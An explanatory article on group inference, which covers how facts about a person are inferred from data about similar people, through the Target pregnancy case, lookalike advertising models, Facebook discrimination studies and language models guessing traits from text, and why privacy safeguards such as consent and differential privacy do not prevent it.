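# Inferring facts about a person from data about similar people, and the limit this sets on privacy safeguards for AI

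## How can data about other people reveal something about you?

Group inference means drawing a conclusion about one person from a pattern in data about similar people. Lenders do it when they score an applicant, advertisers when they guess who is expecting a child, and language models when they estimate a writer's age from her phrasing. The target person, whom the conclusion is about, may have contributed nothing to the data. Often the conclusion concerns a sensitive attribute, a trait such as health, religion, sexual orientation or political opinion. Most people want to control who knows these things about them. But privacy safeguards developed largely out of concern about what happens to the data a person hands over herself.

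Suppose 1,000 volunteers in a health study tell the researchers whether they buy a certain product and whether they have a certain condition.

| | Have the condition | Do not have it | Total | Share with the condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy the product | 60 | 140 | 200 | 30% |
| Do not buy it | 40 | 760 | 800 | 5% |
| Everyone | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

Now a stranger who has never heard of the study buys the product, and someone who has read the results sees her do it. Before the purchase, his best estimate of her chance of having the condition was 10%. That is the base rate, the share of a population that has a trait before anything is known about the individual. After the purchase his estimate is 30%. The step is Bayes' rule:

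P(condition | buys) = P(buys | condition) × P(condition) / P(buys) = 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.3

She gave the study nothing, and her chance of having the condition, as far as the observer can tell, has tripled.

He may well be wrong about her, since seven in ten buyers do not have the condition. He also assumes that she resembles the volunteers. If the researchers recruited them in a clinic's waiting room, both percentages are probably too high for a passer-by. She could not have prevented him from drawing an inference by not buying the product, because an observer who sees her not buying it lowers his estimate from 10% to 5%.

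### The two inputs

The observer combined a cue, meaning a known fact about the target person (here, her purchase), with a population pattern, the statistical link between buying the product and having the condition, which he learned from other people. He needed both, because his estimate would have stayed at 10% without the cue, and he could not have connected the purchase to the condition without the pattern. The purchase served as a proxy, an ordinary fact that carries information about a sensitive attribute, only because the volunteers disclosed both whether they bought the product and whether they had the condition.

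Credit agencies have long worked this way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union describes how the German credit agency SCHUFA predicts whether someone will repay a loan. SCHUFA does this by "assigning a person to a group of other persons with comparable characteristics" and assuming that she will behave as they did.

Machine learning applies the same logic on a larger scale. In *Predictive privacy*, Rainer Mühlhoff (2023), a philosopher at the University of Osnabrück, explains the procedure with a hypothetical case. A platform that wants to predict a trait needs a set of people for whom it holds both the easily available data and the trait itself. Some Facebook users state their sexual orientation in their profiles. Even if they are a small percentage of Facebook's more than two billion users, they number several million. A model trained on their "likes"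 and their stated orientation can then estimate the orientation of everyone else on the platform, including users who left that field blank on purpose. The model combines hundreds of weak cues where the example above has one, but each user's estimate still comes from her own cues and other people's disclosures. The training data need no names, as long as the likes and the orientation in each row belong to the same person.

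Mühlhoff also objects to the leap from a statistic about a population to a prediction about an individual, and calls it the "prediction gap". The study supports the claim that 30% of buyers have the condition, but treating a particular buyer as a likely case is a bet on that person. The objection has some force, since the table doesn't show which buyers have the condition. An insurer can still profit from the pattern by charging every buyer more, without learning who is ill.

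### How this differs from a leak

Group inference differs from what people usually imagine as a loss of privacy, which is someone obtaining a record. Mühlhoff compares group inference with two older kinds of attack that each dominated debate in a different period.

Since the 1960s, the standard fear has been intrusion, in which someone breaks into a place where data are supposed to be safe. In the example, a hacker would copy the volunteers' answers from the researchers' server, and ordinary data security is the defence against this.

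Re-identification became prominent in the 1990s, when hospitals and insurers began to hold large digital databases that researchers wanted to use. The data holder deliberately publishes the records with the names removed, so the attacker steals nothing and instead works out whose records they are. The classic case is from Massachusetts, which released hospital data on about 135,000 state employees and their dependents after removing names, addresses and social security numbers. Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist, found the governor's record by linkage, which means matching the details left in the file against details available elsewhere. In the example, the attacker would work out which of the 1,000 rows belongs to a volunteer he knows.

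Prediction, the third kind of attack, has been widespread since about 2010. The attacker applies a pattern found in other people's data to a stranger who isn't in that data, without breaking into a system or unmasking anyone. Mühlhoff argues that this threat reaches more people than the older two, because a finished model can run on millions of people at almost no extra cost. He coined the term "predictive privacy" for the interest it threatens.

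Statisticians make a similar distinction. They use the term disclosure when a data release reveals something about an identifiable person. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *What types of disclosures can take place* distinguishes identity disclosure, where someone can link a known individual to a released record, from attribute disclosure, where someone can learn a new characteristic of an individual from the released data. It separately lists inferential disclosure, where the release lets someone estimate a person's characteristic more accurately than before. The 30% estimate is an inferential disclosure. The centre says the usual techniques of disclosure control are not meant to prevent this type.

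In 1954 Hammond and Horn published the first statistics linking cigarettes to death from lung cancer. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) considers a smoker born between 1981 and 1996 who pays a higher insurance premium because of that link. The paper concedes that the inference about the smoker's risk clearly harms the smoker, but the study behind it cannot have used the smoker's data because it took place decades before the smoker was born. Blocking the inference would require suppressing the finding that smoking causes cancer.

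Many statisticians therefore apply a causal test. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), also written about the US census, counts an unwanted inference about a person as a privacy breach only if including that person's own information caused it. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022) gives an example in which Alice knows that Bob lived in Montana in 2010, and the published tables show that 89.4% of respondents there gave their race as "White Alone". She can guess Bob's answer with some confidence without learning anything from his form.

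Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *SoK*, turned the causal test into a measurement. They altered a standard benchmark table of personal records in several ways, producing versions that an agency might publish in place of the original. Their simulated attacker knew everything in a person's record except whether that person's income was high or low, and used the published version to guess. They ran the attack on people whose records were in the original table and on people from the same population whose records were not. Always giving the same answer scores 50, and perfect guessing scores 100. When the publisher had only blanked out risky cells, the attack scored 92.8 on people in the table and 72.8 on outsiders. The 20-point gap is disclosure in the strict sense, since it exists only because those people's records were in the table. With Synthpop, a program that replaces the real records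 with artificial ones that have similar statistics, the scores were 73.7 and 72.1. The gap almost vanished, but the attacker still scored far above 50 on outsiders through group inference.

Not everyone treats inferring facts about a person from other people's data as merely statistics. *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* (2010) pointed out that a model of a whole population can predict private facts about individuals quite accurately, even though any single person's data hardly changes the model. The paper left open whether learning about someone who never revealed anything counts as an attack.

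The same distinction applies to language models. A model may leak a phone number by repeating it from its training data. It may also guess a stranger's age or location from an innocuous post, even if it has no stored record of that stranger. In *Position*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) list these as two of five kinds of incident. They sorted 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, and found that 92% dealt with memorised training data or with protecting users' chats from direct exposure. The remaining 8% covered inference and two other problems.

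### The Target story

The best-known case of group inference comes from the American retailer Target, and it is really two stories of very different quality.

*How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (Duhigg, 2012), a *New York Times Magazine* article, reported how Target predicted which of its customers were likely to be pregnant. Its marketers wanted to reach women in the second trimester, before public birth records alerted other shops. Andrew Pole, a statistician at the company, and his colleagues studied how shopping changed among women who had given their due dates when they joined Target's baby-shower registry. These women bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester, for instance, and stocked up on calcium, magnesium and zinc in the first 20 weeks. Purchases of about 25 products, taken together, gave each shopper a "pregnancy prediction" score. Pole then applied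 the pattern from the registry to the purchase histories of every regular female shopper in the national database, including women who had told Target nothing about a baby, and got a list of tens of thousands who were probably pregnant.

Duhigg does not report how accurate the scores were. The 87% chance of pregnancy mentioned in his article is for a shopper whom a Target employee made up as an illustration.

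In the second and better-remembered story, a man walked into a Target near Minneapolis, furious that the company was sending coupons for baby clothes and cribs to his daughter, who was still in high school. When the manager phoned some days later to apologise again, the father admitted that she was pregnant. Duhigg heard this from one employee who took part in the conversation, and the article doesn't establish that Pole's model had selected the daughter for the coupons. Target replied that almost all of Duhigg's statements contained inaccurate information but declined to say which.

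Eric Siegel, who runs the conference where Pole described the pregnancy project in 2010, called the link between the model and the daughter unsubstantiated. He also argued, as Piatetsky (2014) reports in *Did Target Really Predict a Teen’s Pregnancy?*, that a father should not have noticed a mailing based on the model, because Target hid its baby coupons among offers for unrelated goods. This argument is weakened by Duhigg's account, which says that Target began hiding the coupons after early tests went badly, but not whether that was before or after the Minneapolis visit. A better objection is the statistical one that the data analyst Kaiser Fung gave Harford (2014), in *Big Data*, that nobody hears about the women who got the coupons and were not pregnant. The anecdote therefore doesn't rule out the possibility that Target sent the coupons to everyone on its mailing list.

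Pole's conference talk is independent evidence that the project existed, while the story about the father rests only on the employee's account. The model is also the part of the case that matters for privacy. The legal scholar Daniel Solove still opens his October 2026 essay, *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, with the case. He writes that shoppers thought they were telling Target about soap and lotion, but they were telling it about their health.

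### The safeguards

Five safeguards are common in privacy law and engineering. Most of them act on the cue or on the identities of the people whose data produced the pattern, and none acts on the pattern itself.

**Consent** is a person's agreement to the use of data about herself. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, it is one of several lawful grounds for processing data, and it must be for "one or more specific purposes". Consent is central to what Solove calls the individual control model, in which companies give notice of what they collect and each person decides whether to accept. In the example, every volunteer agreed to take part. The stranger's consent could affect only whether her cue was collected.

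**Data minimisation** is the rule that an organisation should collect and keep only the personal data it needs for its purpose. The GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary". A shop that follows the rule holds fewer cues about each customer.

**Anonymisation** has a loose and a strict meaning. The *Glossary on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Elliot, Hundepool and colleagues, 2009) defines an anonymised record as one without direct identifiers such as a name. The UK Government Statistical Service's *NSQR glossary* (2018) defines anonymisation more strictly, as a process that turns personal data into unidentifiable data. The Massachusetts hospital file met only the first definition. Under either definition, the people protected are those in the data set.

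**Differential privacy** is a mathematical guarantee that a published result would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's record. Typically the publisher adds random noise, so that the 60 in the table might come out as 58 or 61. Formally, a randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

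Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, one volunteer's record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 1.11, and at ε = 1 by a factor of at most about 2.72. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes the technique as a way to quantify the risk to individuals "when their information appears in a dataset".

**Deletion** is the removal of a person's data after collection, usually at her request. The GDPR's right to erasure covers only data about the person making the request. A volunteer who regrets joining the study can ask the researchers to remove her row. The stranger can ask the shop to erase her purchase, but she has no row in the study to remove.

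## How do lookalike models find similar people?

Target's analysts started with women who had given their due dates and looked for other shoppers who resembled them. Advertising platforms have turned this procedure into a standard product, the lookalike model, which ranks people by how closely they resemble the people on a given list. The list, called the seed audience, usually consists of an advertiser's existing customers, and the advertiser doesn't have to know what they have in common. *A Sub-linear, Massive-scale Look-alike Audience Extension System* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2016) describes a Yahoo system in which the advertiser supplies only a list of customers. Facebook introduced its version in 2013. *Digital Voodoo Dolls* (2021) points out that a company can build such a model without its users' knowledge or permission.

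### From a seed list to an audience

Suppose a charity gives a platform the email addresses of 2,500 donors. The platform matches the addresses to accounts, then uses the data it already holds about those accounts.

*Real-time Attention Based Look-alike Model for Recommender System* (Liu, Ge and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that Tencent built for the news feed of WeChat, China's largest messaging app. Its inputs include each user's age, gender, location, interests, searches, shopping, subscriptions and social connections. In raw form, this data can run to millions of columns, most of them empty, so a neural network compresses it into an embedding, a much shorter list of numbers. Tencent trains the network to predict which items each user will choose, so people who behave alike end up with similar numbers. No single number in an embedding stands for religion or pregnancy, but several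 together may carry information about either.

The platform then compares users with the seed. One way is to look for the seed's nearest neighbours, often by cosine similarity:

cos(u, s) = (u · s) / (|u| × |s|)

Here u and s are the embeddings of a user and a seed member. The result is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The simplest score for a user is her average similarity to everyone in the seed, but this works badly for mixed lists. If half the charity's donors are pensioners and half are students, a student resembles only half the list and gets a mediocre average. Tencent therefore combines two similarities. The first, with a weight of 0.3, compares the user with a summary of the whole seed. The second, with a weight of 0.7, compares her with a summary weighted towards the seed members most like her.

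The other way is to train a classifier, a model that separates the seed from everyone else. Logistic regression, a common choice, gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and converts the sum into the probability that a person belongs to the seed. Liu and colleagues report that classifiers are more accurate than simple similarity scores but slow, because the platform must train a new one for each seed. *Learning to Expand Audience via Meta Hybrid Experts and Critics* (2021) describes a later, faster design that trains a general model in advance and then adjusts it to each seed.

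Many companies combine the two. According to *Finding Lookalike Customers for E-Commerce Marketing* (2023), Walmart first searches all its customers for similar ones, then ranks them by similarity or with a separate classifier. The paper also describes a nearest-neighbour search at LinkedIn and an embedding-based system at Pinterest.

The two methods can rank different people highest. *Reframing Audience Expansion through the Lens of Probability Density Estimation* (2023) points out that the people a classifier scores highest need not be those who most resemble the seed. If donors typically visit charity websites five times a month and other people never do, a logistic regression will score someone who visits 50 times above someone who visits five times, although the person who visits five times is more like the typical donor.

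Finally, the platform sorts users by score and keeps the top of the list, whose length the advertiser usually sets as a share of the population. Facebook's tool let advertisers choose between 1% and 10% of a country's users. Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) note in *Algorithms that “Don’t See Color”* that the smallest option in the United States came to 2.3 million people, whatever the size of the seed.

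### Training without negative examples

The charity has a list of people who give but no list of people who would refuse, because it has never asked them. A classifier needs examples of both, so platforms usually draw a random sample of users outside the seed and treat them as refusers. But some of those users are the people the charity hopes to find. A classifier that perfectly separated the seed from everyone else would be useless, since it would reject every future donor.

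The method can still work if the seed is a random draw from all donors. Leaving the 2,500 existing donors aside, say the platform has a million users, of whom 1%, or 10,000, would donate if asked. There are then 12,500 donors in all, and the charity's list contains one in five of them. For a user with features x, a classifier trained on everyone estimates

P(on the list | x) = P(on the list | donor, x) × P(donor | x) = 0.2 × P(donor | x)

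A user whose true chance of donating is 8% gets a score of 1.6%. Every score is too low by the same factor, so the scores still rank users correctly, which is all the charity needs.

Real lists are rarely random samples. If the charity found most of its donors at golf clubs, the factor is above 0.2 for people who resemble golfers and below 0.2 for others. Golfers then rank higher whether or not they are generous, and the training data can't correct this error. The charity can measure its success rate only by writing to the people on the new list and counting the gifts, so it learns nothing about the people the model left out.

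### Eight times better than chance

Suppose 8% of the model's top 10,000 users would donate. Marketers measure such a list by its lift, the rate inside the list divided by the base rate. Here the lift is 8% / 1% = 8. The purchase in the health study had a lift of 3, because it raised the chance of the condition from 10% to 30%. Assume each letter costs €1 and each donor gives €25.

| | 10,000 users at random | The model's top 10,000 |
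| --- | --- | --- |
| Would donate | 100 | 800 |
| Would not donate | 9,900 | 9,200 |
| Gifts | €2,500 | €20,000 |
| Cost of letters | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Result | −€7,500 | +€10,000 |

The charity breaks even if 4% of recipients give. On this list 8% give, which turns a loss into a healthy surplus even though the list is wrong about the other 92%. Each mistake wastes one letter. The list also misses 9,200 of the 10,000 people who would have donated, but the charity never finds this out.

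The same list is a poor guide to individuals. Anyone who assumed that every person on it was a donor would be wrong more than nine times in ten. The charity has learned that a particular person on the list has about an 8% chance of giving instead of 1%. That is real information about her, as it would be if the seed were a clinic's patients and the trait an illness. But an advertiser can make money from such information without being right about anyone in particular, so commercial success is weak evidence that a model reveals much about a given person.

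Lift usually falls as the list grows, because the best matches come first. If the top 100,000 users included 3,000 donors, the lift would be 3 and the charity would lose €25,000. A cut-off set as a share of the population can also guarantee errors. If 230,000 American users have a trait, at least nine in ten people on a list of 2.3 million will lack it, however good the model is.

### How the seed passes on its makeup

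The golf-club problem becomes serious when a list is lopsided by gender, race or age. Deleting those columns from the data tends not to fix it. Suppose a classifier is trained, without a gender column, to separate a seed of 10,000 women from a random sample of users. The main systematic difference between the two sets is gender and whatever goes with it, so the classifier gives weight to every feature that correlates with gender and becomes a gender classifier.

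A lawsuit made it possible to test this on a real platform. In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organisation, and others sued Facebook for letting landlords and estate agents exclude protected groups from seeing their ads. In a settlement a year later, Facebook agreed to change its Lookalike Audiences tool for ads about housing, jobs and credit. The modified tool, Special Ad Audiences, could not use eight profile fields: age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, "interested in" and ZIP code (listed in an earlier version of the paper by Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019). Advertisers could still use both tools, so the researchers could give each the same seeds and compare the results.

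For gender, the researchers used public voter records from New York to make seven seed audiences of 10,000 people each, ranging from all women to all men. They had both tools build an audience from each seed, and showed those audiences the same neutral ad for Google's search engine. When the seed was all women, 96.1% of the people who saw the ad were women with the ordinary tool, and 91.2% with the eight fields removed. When the seed was all men, more than 99% were men with the ordinary tool, and more than 95% with the fields removed. An evenly split seed led to an audience of about 70% men, so a general tendency in Facebook's system to show the ad to women can't explain the results from the all-women seed.

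The age results were similar. Seeds aged 18 to 24 produced audiences with an average age of 21.9 with both tools. For seeds aged 65 and over, removing the fields lowered the average audience age by up to six years, but the audience was still far older than the one built from young voters.

Facebook doesn't report the race of the people who see an ad, so Sapiezynski and colleagues measured it indirectly. They built seeds of 10,000 Black or 10,000 white voters from North Carolina, and for each race they also uploaded a reference list of 900,000 other voters. Facebook tells advertisers roughly how many people an ad could reach each day. The researchers excluded a reference list from an audience and used the drop in this estimate to work out what share of the active users on that list was in the audience.

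| Seed | Tool | Share of Black reference list included | Share of white reference list included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

None of the people on the reference lists were in the seeds, so this is strictly group inference. With a seed of Black people, the ordinary tool selected Black voters at 3.8 times the rate of white voters, and the tool that was supposed to be fairer did so at 5.1 times the rate. The skew remained even though the settlement had removed ZIP code, a well-known proxy for race in a country with segregated housing. Seeds of registered Democrats and Republicans showed the same pattern, but more weakly. The researchers call the racial results suggestive, because most of the people in these nationwide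 audiences were on neither reference list.

They also posed as an employer looking for people similar to its staff. They generated about 12 million possible email addresses ending in @fb.com, and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to accounts. They then used these presumed Facebook employees as a seed for the Special Ad tool. The resulting audience for a generic job ad was 88% men, compared with 54% when the seed was 11,000 random Americans. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of the audience, compared with 15% for the random seed. Facebook reported that 63% of its employees were men, so the audience was more heavily male than the workforce. This was a single experiment with one employer, and nobody knows how typical the result is.

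Part of the skew arises later, when the platform decides which members of an audience see an ad. Sapiezynski and colleagues kept the audience from the random seed and changed only the ad. The people who saw the ad for supermarket jobs were 72% women, and those who saw the ad for jobs in artificial intelligence were 66% men. They didn't accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement, and regarded the results as a natural consequence of how such systems work.

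### The housing settlement of 2022

On 21 June 2022 the US Department of Justice sued Meta, formerly Facebook, and announced a settlement the same day. It was the department's first case about algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* (2022) lists three complaints: that Meta let advertisers target housing ads by protected characteristics, that its lookalike tool used such characteristics to find similar users, and that its delivery algorithms used them to choose who saw an ad. Meta denied wrongdoing, Reuters (2022) reported, but agreed to pay $115,054, the highest penalty the law allowed.

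Meta also agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads. Cormican (2022) announced in *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers* that Meta was also withdrawing the tool for job and credit ads, which it was not required to do. Meta had to build a new mechanism for the delivery stage, the Variance Reduction System, under court oversight that the Department of Justice said would last until 27 June 2026.

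The system compares the people who see an ad with the people who could have seen it. For each group, it calculates the absolute difference between the expected and actual share of impressions (single displays of an ad). It then adds these differences and halves the sum to get the variance. If men and women were each expected to receive 50% of impressions, but men received 40% and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. When the variance is too high, the system raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular viewers. Among housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, 91.7% had to have a variance of no more than 10% by gender, and 81% had to meet the same limit by race.

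Meta calculates the racial figures by group inference. It estimates each user's race from their surname and ZIP code, using the known distribution of names and places across racial groups. The company therefore infers a sensitive attribute to check that its other inferences don't rely on it. The only obvious alternative is to ask every user.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system from outside by running pairs of identical ads, one with the correction and one without. The correction reduced the variance, but advertisers paid more for each unique person reached. The settlement counts impressions, which a platform can balance by showing an ad repeatedly to the same few members of a group or by showing it less to everyone else. Imana and colleagues found that a method that splits the advertiser's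 budget reached more people in every group at lower cost than Meta's system did, so the extra cost came from Meta's design and was not necessary for fairness.

### What platforms offer in 2026

Advertisers can still buy lookalike lists, but the two largest advertising platforms increasingly treat them as hints about whom to show an ad. Meta's developer page *Special Ad Categories* (2026) says that lookalike audiences are unavailable for ads about housing, jobs and financial products if the advertiser is in the United States or the ad reaches people in the United States, Canada or Europe. Other advertisers can use them.

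Google offers lookalike segments mainly in Demand Gen, a type of campaign that runs on YouTube, Gmail and other Google services. An advertiser uploads a seed and picks a narrow, balanced or broad segment, equal to 2.5%, 5% or 10% of users in the target area. Until March 2026 these were firm limits. Since then, the trade news site PPC Land reports, Google's models may go beyond the segment when they predict better results outside it. Advertisers can opt out and keep the old limits, according to Google's help pages. In September 2026 PPC Land found that Google had documented lookalike segments for its Video campaigns too, with the same three percentages as firm limits and a minimum seed of just over 100 matched people.

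Both companies also sell targeting that needs no list. Google's comparison of its campaign types includes one that runs across all its channels with "No hard targeting", where the advertiser can only steer the system with goals and suggestions. Meta's equivalent is Advantage+ Audience. Jon Loomer, who writes for Facebook advertisers, reports in *Special Ad Categories and Algorithmic Targeting* that it is now on by default even for housing, job and financial ads, where Meta once barred it. Loomer doubts that this could lead to discrimination, since the advertiser no longer selects people by age or gender. The supermarket and AI job ads are evidence against his view, because Facebook's delivery system split their audiences by gender even though the advertiser hadn't selected by age or gender.

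When an advertiser doesn't supply a list, the platform can itself collect the examples the system needs to learn from. Tencent's news feed did this in 2019. The seed for each article was the people who had clicked on it, up to the latest 3 million, and the system regrouped them every five minutes. Google and Meta probably do something similar with people who click or buy. If so, the people who responded to an ad for a diabetes app would become a seed of people likely to have diabetes, even though nobody had decided to make such a list.

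Conversations with chatbots are a newer source of cues. Meta announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's exchanges with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the posts and ads they see. It said it would not use conversations about topics such as religion, health or political views to target ads. Like the removal of the eight profile fields in 2019, this exclusion doesn't prevent sensitive facts from being inferred from other cues. For example, a question about unscented lotion isn't obviously about health, but it can suggest that someone is pregnant.

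## How accurate are these inferences about a single person?

The charity made money from a list that was wrong about 92% of the people on it. Someone who wants to know about one particular person needs a stricter measure of how often a model is right when it makes a given guess, and many published accuracy figures don't measure this.

### The Facebook likes study

The best-known figures come from *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013). The researchers used data from 58,466 American volunteers, who shared their profiles through a Facebook app and had "liked" a total of 55,814 different things, from bands to slogans. They compressed each person's likes into at most 100 numbers and used regression to predict traits from those numbers. They tested the model only on people left out of its training data.

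| Trait | Reported figure |
| --- | --- |
| African American or Caucasian | 95% |
| Male or female | 93% |
| Gay or straight (men) | 88% |
| Democrat or Republican | 85% |
| Christian or Muslim | 82% |
| Gay or straight (women) | 75% |
| Parents stayed together until the user was 21 | 60% |

The results section defines these numbers as the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well the model ranks people. In 88% of random pairs of one gay man and one straight man from the sample, the gay man has the higher score. Random scores would give 50%. Writers often misreport these numbers as the share of people whom the model classified correctly. Solove, for example, writes that the researchers correctly inferred party affiliation 85% of the time and race 95% of the time. The mistake is easy to make because the abstract says the model "correctly discriminates" between gay and straight men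 in 88% of cases.

Picking out the gay man from a pair is easier than judging a single profile, because an observer doesn't normally know that exactly one of two men is gay. AUC also doesn't depend on how rare a trait is. By the researchers' labels, 4.3% of the men in the sample were gay. Someone who called every man straight would classify 95.7% of them correctly, but the AUC would be only 50%, because giving every man the same score doesn't rank them.

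For traits measured on a scale, the paper reports correlations between predicted and actual values of 0.75 for age, 0.43 for openness (a personality trait), 0.39 for intelligence and 0.17 for satisfaction with life. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people that the prediction accounts for, which is 56% for age but only 18% for openness and 3% for life satisfaction. Kosinski and colleagues point out that likes predicted openness almost as well as a personality test did. This is partly because the test was noisy, as people who took it twice got openness scores that correlated at only 0.50. A later meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues found similar correlations, between 0.29 and 0.40, for the five main personality traits, according to *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits and cognitive abilities by social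 network data*.

The study did show that innocuous cues are informative about sensitive attributes. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked anything explicitly gay, so the model relied on popular likes that were only mildly informative, such as "Britney Spears". Even one random like improved the predictions a little, and each further like helped less.

### Rare traits

Suppose 2% of people have a trait, and a model flags those it takes to have it. Its sensitivity, the share of people with the trait whom it flags, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of people without the trait whom it leaves alone, is also 90%. Among 10,000 people the results are:

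| | Have the trait | Do not have it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The model is right about 90% of the population, but only 180 of the 1,160 people it flags, or 15.5%, have the trait. This is because it wrongly flags a tenth of the 9,800 people without the trait, and those 980 people far outnumber the 200 who have it. Flagged people are still more likely to have the trait than the population as a whole, where the rate is 2%.

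The same model's flags are correct much more often when the trait is common. If 10% of people had the trait, half of the flags would be correct, and if 50% had it, nine in ten would be. At a base rate of 2%, the specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 98.2% for half of the flags to be correct.

Translating the Facebook study's figure for gay men this way requires assuming that the scores of gay and straight men follow bell curves of equal width. An AUC of 88% then corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 80% each. Among 1,000 men from the sample, 43 are gay and 957 straight, so the model would flag about 34 gay men and 191 straight men, and only about 15% of its flags would be correct. A stricter cut-off would make each flag more reliable but miss more of the gay men. For Democrats and Republicans, under the same assumption, the 85% corresponds to classifying about 77%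 of people correctly if the two parties are equally large.

### Language models as readers

Kosinski and colleagues needed data on thousands of people with known traits before they could predict anything. A language model has already learned many patterns linking what people write to their traits, so an observer can give it someone's posts and ask about the writer. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first thorough study of this. In one of its examples, a commenter mentions waiting for a "hook turn" at an intersection. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, inferred that the commenter lived in Melbourne, where this manoeuvre is common.

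Staab and colleagues took 520 real Reddit profiles and asked nine models to infer eight attributes from the comments alone. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and place of birth (92.7%), and worst on education (67.8%) and income (62.5%). The researchers estimate that the models did this 240 times faster than human readers and at a hundredth of the cost.

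These scores measure agreement with human readers, because nobody asked the Reddit users themselves. The researchers read the profiles, wrote down what they could infer, and kept only the answers they were at least "quite certain" of. This left 1,066 answers out of a possible 4,160, or about two per profile. They had also chosen forums where people were likely to mention personal facts. The 85.5% therefore covers only cases in which a careful human could already tell, and it is unknown how often GPT-4 would have been right about the other three-quarters. But the human readers could see which forum each comment came from and look things up online, and GPT-4 could do neither.

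Staab and colleagues kept the profiles private, so others can't simply repeat the test with newer models. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, ran a similar attack on two other sets of Reddit-style texts, using the much newer DeepSeek-V3.2. The model inferred 65% of the attributes correctly in one set and 61% in the other. Gender was again easy to infer, at 89% and 94%, but the model got age right only 50% and 39% of the time. These results suggest that 85% is not a general success rate for language models, though the lower scores don't mean that newer models are worse at this, since the texts differ.

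### The Priva-See study

A better test is to ask the person the inference is about. Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, built a phone app called Priva-See, which 465 American adults installed. The app collected contacts, calendar entries, the phone's current location and ten photos, plus reminders on iPhones. When choosing photos, it favoured screenshots, favourites and folders with names like "private". Two open models from Meta's Llama 3 family then drew conclusions about the owner. A final step selected the five conclusions that seemed most sensitive, specific and likely to be true, which the app showed to the owner.

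About a quarter of the conclusions concerned location, 17% finances, 11% relationships, 8.5% medical conditions, 4.5% religion, 2.4% politics and 1.4% sexual orientation. Some were very specific. The system told one participant that they had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and took the drug Concerta, and it gave another their car insurance policy number.

| Participants' rating | Share of conclusions |
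| --- | --- |
| Accurate | 48.8% |
| Somewhat accurate | 16.7% |
| Neither | 3.6% |
| Somewhat inaccurate | 13.1% |
| Extremely inaccurate | 17.8% |

The participants knew the truth about themselves, so their ratings are more trustworthy than labels from strangers. But the system chose its own statements, and some were so vague that they were hard to get wrong. Nearly a quarter were about the user "or someone close to them". For example, "You or someone close to you has a connection to the Jewish community" would be true of many people who are not Jewish. The study had no comparison group who rated statements written about somebody else, so we don't know how many of the accurate ratings a generic profile would also have received.

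Radway and colleagues compare their result with an earlier study in which data brokers were right about gender and age bracket only 24.4% of the time. The comparison is weak because the brokers had to answer a fixed question about everyone, while Priva-See could select the inferences that looked most promising.

When participants explained what was wrong with a conclusion or its reasoning, their most common complaint, at a third of the total, was a false assumption about income. Some of these assumptions came from neighbourhood averages, with the system inferring that a person was prosperous from an address in a prosperous area. This error was probably more common than it would be in the general public, because 29% of the participants earned less than $25,000 a year, compared with 8% of Americans. Another 19% of the complaints were about timing, such as a job the person had since left, and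 12% were about facts that belonged to somebody else. In one case, the system inferred from photos of a person beside a horse that the user probably owned or rode one, but the photos showed the user's daughter.

Photographs mostly contributed details anyone could see, such as a tattoo, a bank card or a screenshot of a betting app. An older review, *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, similarly notes that gender, approximate age and ethnicity can be fairly easy to infer when visible in photographs, and much harder otherwise. In Priva-See, conclusions whose reasoning mentioned screenshots were accurate 53% of the time, compared with 59% for calendar entries and 62% for telephone area codes.

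Radway and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound, since the models were modest and had about three minutes per person. That is plausible for some errors, such as misread acronyms, which a stronger model would make less often. But no model can tell from an address alone which households earn less than their neighbours.

### Traits in single comments

Much simpler tools can also infer something about a person. *Hidden Signals in Language* (Agarwalla and Sayer, 2026) used Reddit comments by people who had stated their gender, age, country or personality type elsewhere on the site. The researchers used a small model to turn each comment into an embedding, then trained logistic regressions and decision trees, which are among the simplest classifiers, to predict the commenter's traits from the embedding. The final round used more than a million comments.

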